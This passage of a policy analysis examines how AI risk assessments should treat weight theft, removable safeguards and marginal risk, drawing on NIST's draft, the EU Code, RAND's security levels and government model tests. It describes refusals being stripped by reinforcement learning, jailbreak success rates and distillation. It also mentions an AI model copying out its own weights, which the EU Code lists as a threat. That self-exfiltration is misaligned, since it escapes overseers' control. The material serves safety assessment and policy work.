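expected harm = harm through the service + (chance of theft × harm from a stolen copy)

If the developer of the invented model keeps it closed with strong safeguards, misuse through the service causes an expected 2 units of harm a year. A stolen copy, which scores 62 once the thief has removed the refusals, would cause 100 units. These figures are invented, as are the chances of theft below.

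| Safeguards on the service | Chance of theft in a year | Harm through the service | Expected harm from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Strong | 2% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Strong | 10% | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Weak | 10% | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Theft is the larger part of the risk when its chance exceeds 2% (2 ÷ 100) with strong safeguards, or 20% with weak ones. So the better a company protects its service, the larger the share of its remaining risk that comes from theft. At a 10% chance of theft, halving misuse through a well-protected service lowers the total risk only from 12 to 11, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to 7.

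Before a model launches, outsiders have no public service to misuse, so stealing the weights is the main way they could misuse the model. The chance of theft also grows over time. For example, a developer with a 5% chance of theft each year has about a 14% chance of at least one theft over three years.

The harm from a stolen copy depends on who takes it. A criminal group might post it online for anyone to use. A government might keep it secret. NIST notes that governments often already have expert scientists and specialised facilities, so the model might add little to their ability to make biological weapons. Suppose a published copy would cause 100 units of harm and a government's secret copy only 5. A 10% chance of theft by a government would then add 0.5 units of expected harm, less than the 1 unit from a 1% chance that criminals steal and publish the model. This argument is weaker for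 hacking, because a government could use a capable model in a very large number of attacks.

### What is known about theft and leaks

There is little public evidence for estimating the chance of theft. The US research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

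Even a long period without known thefts would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose six developers had each gone four years without one. At the 95% confidence level, that record would still be compatible with a yearly chance of theft of about 12% for each developer, so an assessor could not use it to choose a row of the table. The record could also be missing thefts that nobody noticed, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

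Thieves have a strong incentive to steal a model's weights, because running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than $5 per million tokens. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND calls unrestricted abuse at that point "eminently feasible".

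People can also gain access to a closed model without stealing its weights. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practice to guess where the model was located. A company that notices this kind of access can cut it off, which it can't do once someone has the weights.

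The other episode involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies say six China-based AI companies used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Whoever trains the new model decides what it will refuse. But if the original service refuses dangerous questions, the copier has no answers to those questions to train on, so distillation probably transfers general ability better than detailed knowledge of weapons. It is therefore a less effective way than theft to obtain the invented model's 62.

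### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts to work out what protecting weights would take. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes three of them:

| Level | Attackers the security should stop |
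|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL3 | More advanced cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| SL5 | A government that has made the company a priority target |

The speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or becoming reliable at SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on SL4. Companies do not publish this information, so the estimate is an informed guess.

If this is roughly right, a determined government could probably steal the weights of most closed models. Even the top security level does not guarantee complete protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed standard for data centres, describes security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought in 2024 that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

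### NIST's Objective 3

Objective 3 of the NIST draft is to protect the model from unauthorised access "if necessary". Unauthorised access covers obtaining the weights or other information that would help someone recreate the model, and breaking through the security around it. When customers jailbreak a service they are allowed to use, NIST calls this unauthorised use, not unauthorised access.

Under Practice 3.1, the developer assesses whether unauthorised access could create or significantly increase misuse risk and, if so, estimates that risk. NIST suggests considering who might want the model, how skilled they are, how well the developer follows standard cybersecurity practice, and whether an insider might help them. The developer can also hire a team to try to break in.

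This resembles the formula above, but NIST doesn't specify which test result the developer should use to estimate the harm. For the invented model, the developer should use the score of 62, because a thief has no reason to keep the refusals. If the developer had filtered the training data, it should use the score of 58 from after retraining, not the 30 from before, since NIST warns that a thief can train filtered knowledge back into a model.

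Practice 3.2 is about preventing theft. The developer should match its security to the risk, with measures such as blocking large transfers of data, limiting which staff can reach the weights, and requiring two people to approve access. It should also guard against extraction attacks, which try to copy a model through its answers. NIST then gives its firmest advice on theft, which doesn't contain the word "consider":

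- Developers should "only develop a model that relies on confidentiality to manage misuse risk" once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access.
- If they learn that this risk has increased, they should adjust or halt further development until they have it under control.

The invented model's safeguards lower its score to 4 only while outsiders lack the weights. If its developer has weak security, the developer should therefore stop before training the model, not just before releasing it, because theft can happen before launch. However, stopping development halfway does not make the partly trained copy on the company's servers safer. The developer might have to move that copy offline or delete it, which NIST does not mention.

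NIST also does not define "sufficiently", and its advice on which attackers to stop differs between fields. For biological and chemical misuse, a company may not need the highest levels of security unless it identifies sophisticated, well-resourced attackers in its threat assessment. For hacking, NIST says the company's plans should consider whether its security can stop the relevant attackers, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors". This applies wherever theft would undermine an assumption the company relies on, such as that people can reach the model only through an API.

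A developer that follows the biological advice should still account for unskilled attackers who use model weights that a more capable thief has posted online.

### Commitment 6 of the EU Code

Commitment 6, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to protect their models well enough that the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. It applies throughout a model's life, including before release.

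Each signatory writes a Security Goal that names the attackers its security should stop. The goal must always cover insider threats, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies, accidental leaks and an AI model that copies out its own weights. It must also cover outside attackers who do not work for a government. The Code compares these outsiders to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who start with major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company.

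These two groups are close to those the FAR.AI talk associates with SL3, so the Code's minimum is roughly the level the speaker thought many leading developers had already reached or would soon reach. The budget is modest, since a group hoping to sell a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train could reasonably spend more than €1 million on stealing it.

The security measures in Appendix 4 require signatories to keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and set up alerts for when they are copied to devices the company does not manage. Signatories must also limit who can use the weights, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and isolate models so they cannot copy themselves to outside systems.

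Another measure limits how fast data can leave any interface to the weights. This works because the weight files are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the interface allows one megabyte per second, copying it would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 230 days.

A company can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must explain in its Model Report how its security meets the goal, including how far it follows outside guidance such as RAND's. But the Code requires an independent security review only if the company lacks the expertise to check its own security, so the AI Office may have to judge the chance of theft mainly from the company's own account.

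If someone steals the weights, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of the breach. It must also update its Model Report if the theft undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. A theft would undermine that case for the invented model, because the case rested on the 4.

#### Models that do not need this protection

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The invented model does not qualify for this exemption, since it scores 62 without safeguards and the best downloadable model scores 55.

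A company might try to claim the exemption by using the score of the version it ships, which is 4. The Code says that this comparison refers to a single version of each model but does not say which. The shipped version would be a strange choice, because a thief would not be limited by its safeguards. Comparing both models without safeguards would also better fit the Code's purpose.

The Code's duty to protect a model ends once its weights are available for download or the company has securely deleted them. RAND likewise sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. But the Code does not specify who must make the weights available, so on a literal reading the duty also ends if a thief posts them online. The leaked model would then count as downloadable, and the leak would exempt every weaker closed model from Commitment 6, including other companies' models.

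#### Whether a signatory must plan for government hackers

The Code requires a company's Security Goal to cover insiders, non-state attackers and "other expected threat actors", taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. This minimum does not name government attackers, but the last category could include them.

Commitment 6 requires the resulting risk to be acceptable, so a company's goal under Measure 6.1 must cover governments if one would plausibly want the model and could do unacceptable harm with it. A company at the frontier would find it hard to say that it expects no interest from any government. Based on Measure 6.1 alone, a company could fairly argue that the drafters wrote "non-state" deliberately and left it to add governments if it saw a specific threat.

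The company could still conclude that theft by a government is unlikely or would add little harm. It cannot treat the chance as zero, because the safety margin in Measure 4.1 must allow for failures of security measures as well as safeguards. But the Code sets neither the size of that margin nor a minimum chance of theft that the company must assume.

### Assuming theft or requiring security

The best argument for assuming theft is that the assessor does not have to estimate how likely it is. The available evidence is not good enough to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance, and in the invented example that difference changes the total from 3 units to 12. Theft is also irreversible. An assessor who assumes it may be too cautious about some models, but will not approve a dangerous one because a company overstated its security.

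However, this assumption treats a closed model in a well-guarded data centre like one on a public download site. The invented model scores 62, above the danger line of 50, so its developer could not offer it even as a closed service with excellent safeguards. That would stop people from using it to fix software or do medical research. The developer would also have less reason to pay for better security, since it would not change the result.

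Requiring security rewards companies that invest in it, and weights are comparatively easy to protect. They are large files that a company can keep in a few places, and RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full set of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with know-how about training, which spreads through documents, conversations and people's memories.

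Their findings also show why good security for the weights may protect the public only for a while. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, after two years an outsider could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power, without stealing the weights. Stolen know-how could shorten that time. A developer can use the delay to help defenders prepare, but should not count on it lasting.

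The more serious problem with requiring security is checking it. Under both NIST's draft and the Code, a company largely judges for itself whether its security is sufficient, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that it is. RAND's levels would make such claims easier to compare, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their extension of the framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. It sets out what protection against a given attacker would probably require, but not which attackers a company has to stop.

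A sensible compromise would be to disregard theft only by attackers whom the company's security can stop. Suppose the invented model's developer has reached SL3. It could use the figure of 4 when assessing criminals who try to misuse the service, because they probably cannot steal the weights. It would have to use the figure of 62 when assessing a hostile government, and consider what that government could do with the model and whether it might pass the model on. If the risk was unacceptable, the developer would need better security before training the model, as NIST recommends.

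The Code already requires signatories to name the attackers that their security should stop. To adopt this rule, it would need only one more sentence, requiring signatories to assess the model without removable safeguards when considering any attacker not on that list.

California's SB 53 lets each large developer decide in its own framework whether to assess closed models as if their weights were stolen. In China, TC260's 2026 framework mentions stolen weights but does not set out a test for what a thief could do with them.

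## Comparing a model with those already available

A developer may argue that publishing a model would do little harm even if it scores above the developer's danger line with its safeguards off. The invented model scores 62, but anyone can already download a model that scores 55 once its refusals are removed. On this argument, an attacker can already get most of the help, and publication adds only 7 points. That addition is the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

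The comparison usually comes after the tests, and it can reverse their result. The invented model scores 12 points above the danger line of 50, but it is a modest improvement on the best model the public can already download.

### Which versions to compare

Suppose the downloadable model also has refusal training and completes 9 of the 100 tasks as shipped. The developer could then make four comparisons.

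| New model | Model already available | How the new model looks |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as shipped | 9, as shipped | 5 points safer |
| 4, as shipped | 55, safeguards off | 51 points safer |
| 62, safeguards off | 9, as shipped | 53 points more dangerous |
| 62, safeguards off | 55, safeguards off | 7 points more dangerous |

Only the last row describes what publication would change. The first row compares refusals that an attacker would remove from both models, although it looks fair because it treats them alike. A developer could make the mistake in the second row in good faith, because it knows its own model as a finished product but learns about its rivals' models from people who have attacked them.

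A fair comparison uses the version of each model that an attacker could get. For a published model, that is the version without safeguards, and for a closed model it is the public service, including whatever known jailbreaks can get out of it. Comparing both models without safeguards is therefore the wrong approach when the existing model is closed. Suppose a closed model scores 80 in its developer's own tests of a helpful-only version, but 3 through the public service. Outsiders cannot use the helpful-only version, so its score of 80 does not reduce the marginal risk of publishing a new model that scores 62 without safeguards.

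Testers also have to put equal effort into both models. If they spend weeks fine-tuning the new model but only strip the refusals from the old one, they might score the old one at 48 instead of 55, which would double the measured marginal risk to 14. A developer that wants to publish its model has an incentive to do the opposite and put more effort into the old model than into its own.

### Marginal risk in American policy

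US policy on this comparison goes back to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is a Commerce Department agency. It wrote the report for President Biden under Executive Order 14110, after receiving 332 public comments. It counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if the risk meets three conditions:

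- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition of a dual-use model.
- The risk comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that developers have already published.

The invented model easily meets the first condition, because the public would get 4 points from a hosted version and 62 from a published one. The third condition leaves only the 7 points between 55 and 62. NTIA's practical reason for the third condition is that a restriction works best on models that are not yet widely available, because nobody can recall a model that already is.

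Assessing marginal risk is meant to keep the government from restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NTIA warns that this does not make it wise to distribute "an unsafe open model as long as other equally unsafe systems already exist". Publishing a model that scores 62 because one that scores 55 already exists comes close to this. But NTIA was advising the government on policy, and did not turn its warning into a rule that developers could apply to a single release.

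In July 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to permanently rule out restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks, set thresholds, and consider intervening if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also recognized that most research uses models that are already public, so proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its release.

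In its 2025 draft, NIST also counts only added risk and tells developers to account for tools "already available to threat actors", including existing models. This wording fits the comparison well, because a closed model's hidden abilities are not available to an attacker.

NIST is less careful with its other basis for comparison, the "proxy model", which can be any deployed model with similar capabilities, open or closed. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST gives the example of a model A that laboratory studies have shown to help people synthesise viruses. If model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, B's developer might conclude that its risk is manageable.

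That conclusion fails if B's low score comes from refusals, and NIST doesn't specify which version of each model to compare. NIST suggests using a proxy model's real-world record, but a closed proxy's record can mislead. It may be good because the company bans people who misuse the model, which nobody can do for an open-weight model.

### The EU Code's safe reference models

NIST's draft uses whatever attackers already have as its baseline, however dangerous that is. Appendix 2 of the EU Code, in the copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, uses a stricter baseline, a "safe reference model". A signatory whose model is "similarly safe or safer" is exempt from both outside evaluation and publishing a summary of its Model Report.

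A safe reference model must meet three conditions. It must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result. The signatory must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and is assumed to if it developed the model. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

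The new model then has to match the reference in three respects:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety mitigations that would foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

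The downloadable model that scores 55 would probably be ruled out as a reference before any comparison with the invented model. Its score is above the developer's own danger line of 50, which is a reasonable ground for believing that its risk is unacceptable. If its maker released it after July 2025 and has not signed the Code, it is also unlikely to have gone through the Code's assessment. The existence of one dangerous open model therefore does not entitle the developer of another to relief under Appendix 2, although the Code's exemption from security duties does use availability alone as its baseline.

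#### Whether an open model can rely on a closed one

Suppose the developer already runs a closed model that scores 62 with safeguards off and 4 through its service, and that it accepted the risk because of the lower score. It now wants to publish the weights of a second model with identical benchmark scores, using the first, which it knows well, as its reference. Appendix 2 does not require the two models to be released in the same way.

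The second model does not meet the other two requirements. Publishing it creates a new route to harm, in which somebody removes the refusals and shares the modified copy, and the Code lists both release strategy and the removal of guardrails among the sources of risk. The mitigations also differ in a way that would foreseeably raise the risk, since filters and account monitoring protect only the first model.

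The developer would have a weak case for comparing the two models as shipped on the grounds that both have the same refusal training and that the Code's comparison is between single versions. The benchmarks have to follow the Code's rules on model evaluations, which include state-of-the-art elicitation. The loss of the filters would also remain a known difference even if the refusals were identical.

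An open model could probably rely on a closed one in one case, where the closed model scores only 30 with all safeguards switched off. The closed model's risk was then acceptable without safeguards, so an open model that also scores 30 loses nothing important when they are removed. The developer would still have to consider whether wider access makes a material difference. In this comparison the Code comes very close to a removal assumption, because an open model can rely on a closed one only if the closed model would have been acceptable without the safeguards that publication removes.

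### How governments measure what is already available

To use any of these rules, an assessor needs to know how capable existing models are. CAISI and AISI have published several measurements of Chinese open-weight models. The most relevant is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), because the two institutes tested Moonshot AI's model before its weights were public.

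| Test | Models and tasks | Main result | Safeguards during the capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | Three DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks | The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Not reported, but a separate test bypassed them |
| CAISI, November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks | 50.5% on one hacking benchmark, against 66.7% for the best American model | Not reported |
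| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 months behind the American frontier | CAISI ran the weights itself, so the service's filters were absent; refusals not reported |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier | On, but hardly a hindrance |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on 41 software vulnerabilities and one simulated network | Step 17 of 32 in the network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models | On for Kimi K3, without stopping it; system-level safeguards off for the American models |

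None of these tests retrained the open model to remove its refusals. This probably made little difference for the models tested in July 2026, since their safeguards blocked so little. For an open model with effective safeguards, the same method would underestimate the baseline and exaggerate how much the next release adds.

In the September 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested safeguards separately. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. That is a large difference for someone using a chat service, but it matters much less for gpt-oss, the only open-weight model among the four American ones in the evaluation, because users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

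#### Turning scores into months

To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method that examiners use to grade students and questions at the same time. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model completes the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds on a given task. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model released some eight months earlier.

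The invented model's advance from 55 to 62 raises the odds of success from 1.22 to 1.63, or by a third. If the tasks were all equally hard, that would be about 50 points on the same scale, roughly a ninth of the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

How many months the model lags depends heavily on the tasks tested. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and included some non-public ones, on which the model did worse. A company usually wants its model to look capable, so its published scores may be a poor baseline for others. A rival that trusted DeepSeek's figures would overestimate what people could already download, and so understate what its own model added.

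AISI, which tested only hacking, placed the same DeepSeek model five months behind on short tasks, where it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In a simulated attack on a company network, the DeepSeek model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. The overall gap in hacking was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. AISI notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

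The choice of hacking benchmark can determine whether an assessment finds that a model adds risk. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, 8.3 points above gpt-oss, the best of the other open-weight models tested. On Cybench it scored 40.0%, 9.5 points below gpt-oss, so an assessor who used only that benchmark would have found no marginal risk.

AISI's figures also show that two models with equal scores may not be equally dangerous. On short tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for every one with Opus 4.5. A comparison of success rates alone would miss this difference, but NIST's draft tells developers to consider whether a model lowers the cost of malicious activity.

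#### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23. The institutes could therefore measure an open model's marginal risk before anyone could download it, which NTIA had feared would be impossible.

Before Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network attack, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2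 reached step 11.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although its average of 17 steps makes the advance look modest. Four closed models had completed the attack before it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). A real attacker would probably have fewer chances, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

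The assessment measures two gaps in ability that are easy to confuse. The gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 shows what publishing Kimi K3 would add to the models that people can already download. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, which were tested with their system-level safeguards disabled, shows how far open models have to go to match abilities that already exist in models offered as a service. NTIA called the time this takes the "policymaking runway" and advised the government to track it, because restrictions work best before an ability first appears in an open model. On AISI's July figures, the runway for hacking is 4 to 7 months.

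Neither institute had the power to use these results to delay the release. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### How small steps raise the baseline

The comparison has a serious weakness when every developer uses it. If each one publishes its model whenever it is no more than 8 points above the best already available, and each new release is 7 points better than the last, every release passes, however large the total increase becomes.

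| Release | Score with safeguards off | Above the best model then available | Above the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 41 | – | – |
| First | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| Second | 55 | 7 | 14 |
| Third (the invented model) | 62 | 7 | 21 |
| Fourth | 69 | 7 | 28 |
| Fifth | 76 | 7 | 35 |

Every release passes, although the second crosses the danger line of 50 and the fifth exceeds it by 26 points. Each developer has acted consistently, and none has published a model that looked much worse than those already available.

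CAISI's results for real models follow a similar pattern. On CVE-Bench, DeepSeek R1 scored 26.7% and its May 2025 update scored 36.0%. In August gpt-oss reached 42.2%, and in November Kimi K2 Thinking reached 50.5%. Each gain was less than 10 points, but the best score among these open models nearly doubled in about ten months. Any of the developers could have defended a release by comparing it with the models already available, though they may never have done so.

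Appendix 2 of the Code lets signatories disregard minor increases in capability, which could add up if each new model became the reference for the next. The appendix partly guards against this. Unless a model predates the Code, it can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. On the better reading, a model excused from part of the assessment therefore doesn't qualify, and the next model must be compared with the original reference. If that reference loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

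DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 has no fixed reference point for its lowest tier, so a model that needs a red-line analysis today would move into that tier as soon as someone published a stronger open-weight model.

A danger line fixed in advance would also stop the series, at the second release. The developer could still move the line for a good reason, such as evidence that hospitals and power companies had repaired the weaknesses an attacker would use. NIST's draft guidance allows this, since NIST tells developers there to take account of society's defences. Another company's release of a model that scores 55 would not be a good reason, because it does not repair those weaknesses.

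NTIA's wording suggests another remedy, which is to assess models as a group. NTIA asks whether a "future set" of models, rather than a single model, would add substantially to the risk. A government that considered the last three releases in the table together would compare 76 with 55 and find a difference of 21.

### What refusing a release achieves

Defenders of the comparison can reply that refusing to publish a model does little good when attackers already have an equivalent, and that it deprives honest users of a useful model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that businesses across the American economy already widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance. If an American developer withheld a model of equal ability, those businesses would be left with the Chinese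 one, and criminals would lose nothing.

How good this reply is depends on how long the equivalent would take to appear:

harm avoided by withholding = extra harm per month × months until someone else publishes an equivalent

If an equivalent is already available, the number of months is zero and the reply is correct. For the invented model, which scores 62, the number is above zero because the best alternative scores 55. Suppose the extra 7 points would cause 3 units of harm a month, and in four months a competitor will publish a model that also scores 62. Withholding the invented model then avoids 12 units of harm. It also gives defenders four months to find and fix weaknesses with closed models, which is the use AISI sees for the gap between open and closed models.

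The reply also assumes that the other developers' plans are fixed. If the competitor is waiting to see whether a score of 62 becomes normal, publishing the invented model also shortens the competitor's assessment, because the competitor's own model, at 62, will then add nothing to what is available. If both developers withhold their models, the best downloadable model stays at 55 until a third developer releases a better one.

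## Whether a safeguards-removed standard amounts to a ban on open weights

A full safeguards-removed standard would require a developer to measure what its model can do with the safeguards off, disregard every safeguard that the expected attacker could remove, and keep the weights private if the result was above a danger threshold. None of the official documents quite contains this standard. Opponents of two milder texts, NIST's first draft and California's SB 1047, argued that even those would in effect stop companies from publishing capable models.

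### Why critics call it a ban

Suppose two companies have each trained the invented model, which scores 4 as shipped and 62 with its safeguards off, and the danger line is 50. The first company offers it as a service. Its customers can't switch off the filters or retrain the model, so the assessor counts the safeguards and, if the weights are secure enough, the company can launch. The second company wants to publish the weights. Once it does, it can't monitor users, ban anyone or recall a copy, and the assessor disregards the model's refusal training because an attacker would remove it. The same rule applies to both, but only the first company can comply by adding safeguards.

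The difference grows as models improve. The closed company can release models that score 75 and then 90, provided its safeguards keep up, while the open company has to stay below 50 every time. The rule would therefore cap the scores of open-weight models even if it never mentioned them.

The AI Alliance made a version of this argument in its comments on NIST's 2024 draft, which recommended that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour. The Alliance called these recommendations "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models", and said that much of the value of open models comes from the lack of central control. It also worried that the draft's objective on model theft would imply that models should be closed. It wanted developers of open models to red-team and fine-tune them before release, publish user guides and safety tools,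 set up feedback channels and reward people who report flaws. If an assessment assumes that safeguards will be removed, hardly any of these measures would help a model that scored above the risk threshold.

Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a US technology policy think tank, called NIST's draft guidance "inherently hostile to open sourcing AI models" and singled out its practices on release decisions. Several of NIST's example safeguards, such as limiting who can use a model or rolling it back to an earlier version, are impossible once the weights are public. Jung wanted NIST to write separate guidance for open and closed models, or at least to mark which practices applied to which.

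Both comments overstate how restrictive the draft was. It was voluntary, and a developer could have cited its model's refusal training as a reason to publish the weights. The argument that the standard amounts to a ban is stronger against one that assumes safeguards will be removed, because developers could no longer cite that training. It would be stronger still if the assumption were written into a statute with penalties.

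One reply is that the two companies in the example create different risks even though they have the same model. Publishing the weights gives an attacker a model that scores 62, while a well-run service does not. That is a good reason to treat the companies differently, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about the standard's effect, because the open company has no safeguard to add if its model scores above the threshold.

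### What would remain open

Defenders of the standard mainly argue that it would affect few models. *Beyond the binary*, a July 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that the hosting site Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models. Even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others. Most models on the site are probably far from being able to help with a biological weapon, and an inexpensive first test could confirm that for many of them.

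The report proposes tiers of access, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safer. Most models would stay fully open. For a frontier model above the safety threshold that is still useful to science, the developer could limit downloads to researchers whose credentials it has checked, as some medical databases do. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights.

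One careless or dishonest researcher could turn a restricted-tier release into a public one, so the Centre wants approved users to meet security standards. It also raises the possibility that some future models will be too capable for any tier to be safe, which would leave most of the world without access to them. That concedes much of the critics' case, though the Centre regards the outcome as a natural consequence of a robust policy. It does not say what scores would place a model in each tier.

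Defenders also point out that a developer above the line still has options. The invented model shows how much each is worth.

| Option | What the developer has to show | Result for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | The score stays below 50 even after hostile retraining | Fails in the earlier example, with a score of 58 |
| Stage the release | That the service or vetted access is safe enough for now | Can launch without public weights, which need a further assessment |
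| Show low marginal risk | Attackers can already get almost the same help | Depends on whether the standard tolerates 7 points over the best downloadable model |
| Wait for better defences | Society can now withstand more capable attackers | Passes if the line rises above 62 |

Only some of these options lead to public weights. Staging a release gives the developer time to find problems, but the model still scores 62 when the trial ends. Tse and colleagues say that the choice is often about which release channel is appropriate, rather than whether to release at all. That is true for the developer of a useful product, but a company that wants to publish weights will not see an API as a substitute.

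The marginal-risk option makes the standard least like a ban, but it also weakens the standard most. A series of releases that each add a little risk can take open models far above the risk threshold, which would otherwise be a firm limit.

A safeguards-removed standard would ban open weights only for models above a certain capability level, and only while nobody can build safeguards that last. If the whole frontier moves above that level, the ban would cover every new frontier model.

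### How gpt-oss passed

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models, in August 2025. The company tried to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could if they had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

OpenAI first removed the refusals through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

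The company then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version trained with a web browser and on specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. The hacking version trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions, with a browser and a set of hacking tools. OpenAI kept the professional-level puzzles out of training to use as a test.

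For comparison, OpenAI tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model o3. It used a helpful-only version of o3 in the biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

One biology test shows why testing gpt-oss only as released would have been useless. The test consists of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, and experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused every question, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. On tests of debugging laboratory protocols, even the retrained version scored lower than the experts. The retrained version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on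 the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though on most tests one of the three rivals came close to the ordinary gpt-oss.

Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The model had never refused these tasks, and its failures were mostly due to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches. In simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the testers gave it hints. None of the other elicitation methods OpenAI tried added more than four percentage points.

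OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI published the weights and says the findings contributed to that decision.

#### What the result proves

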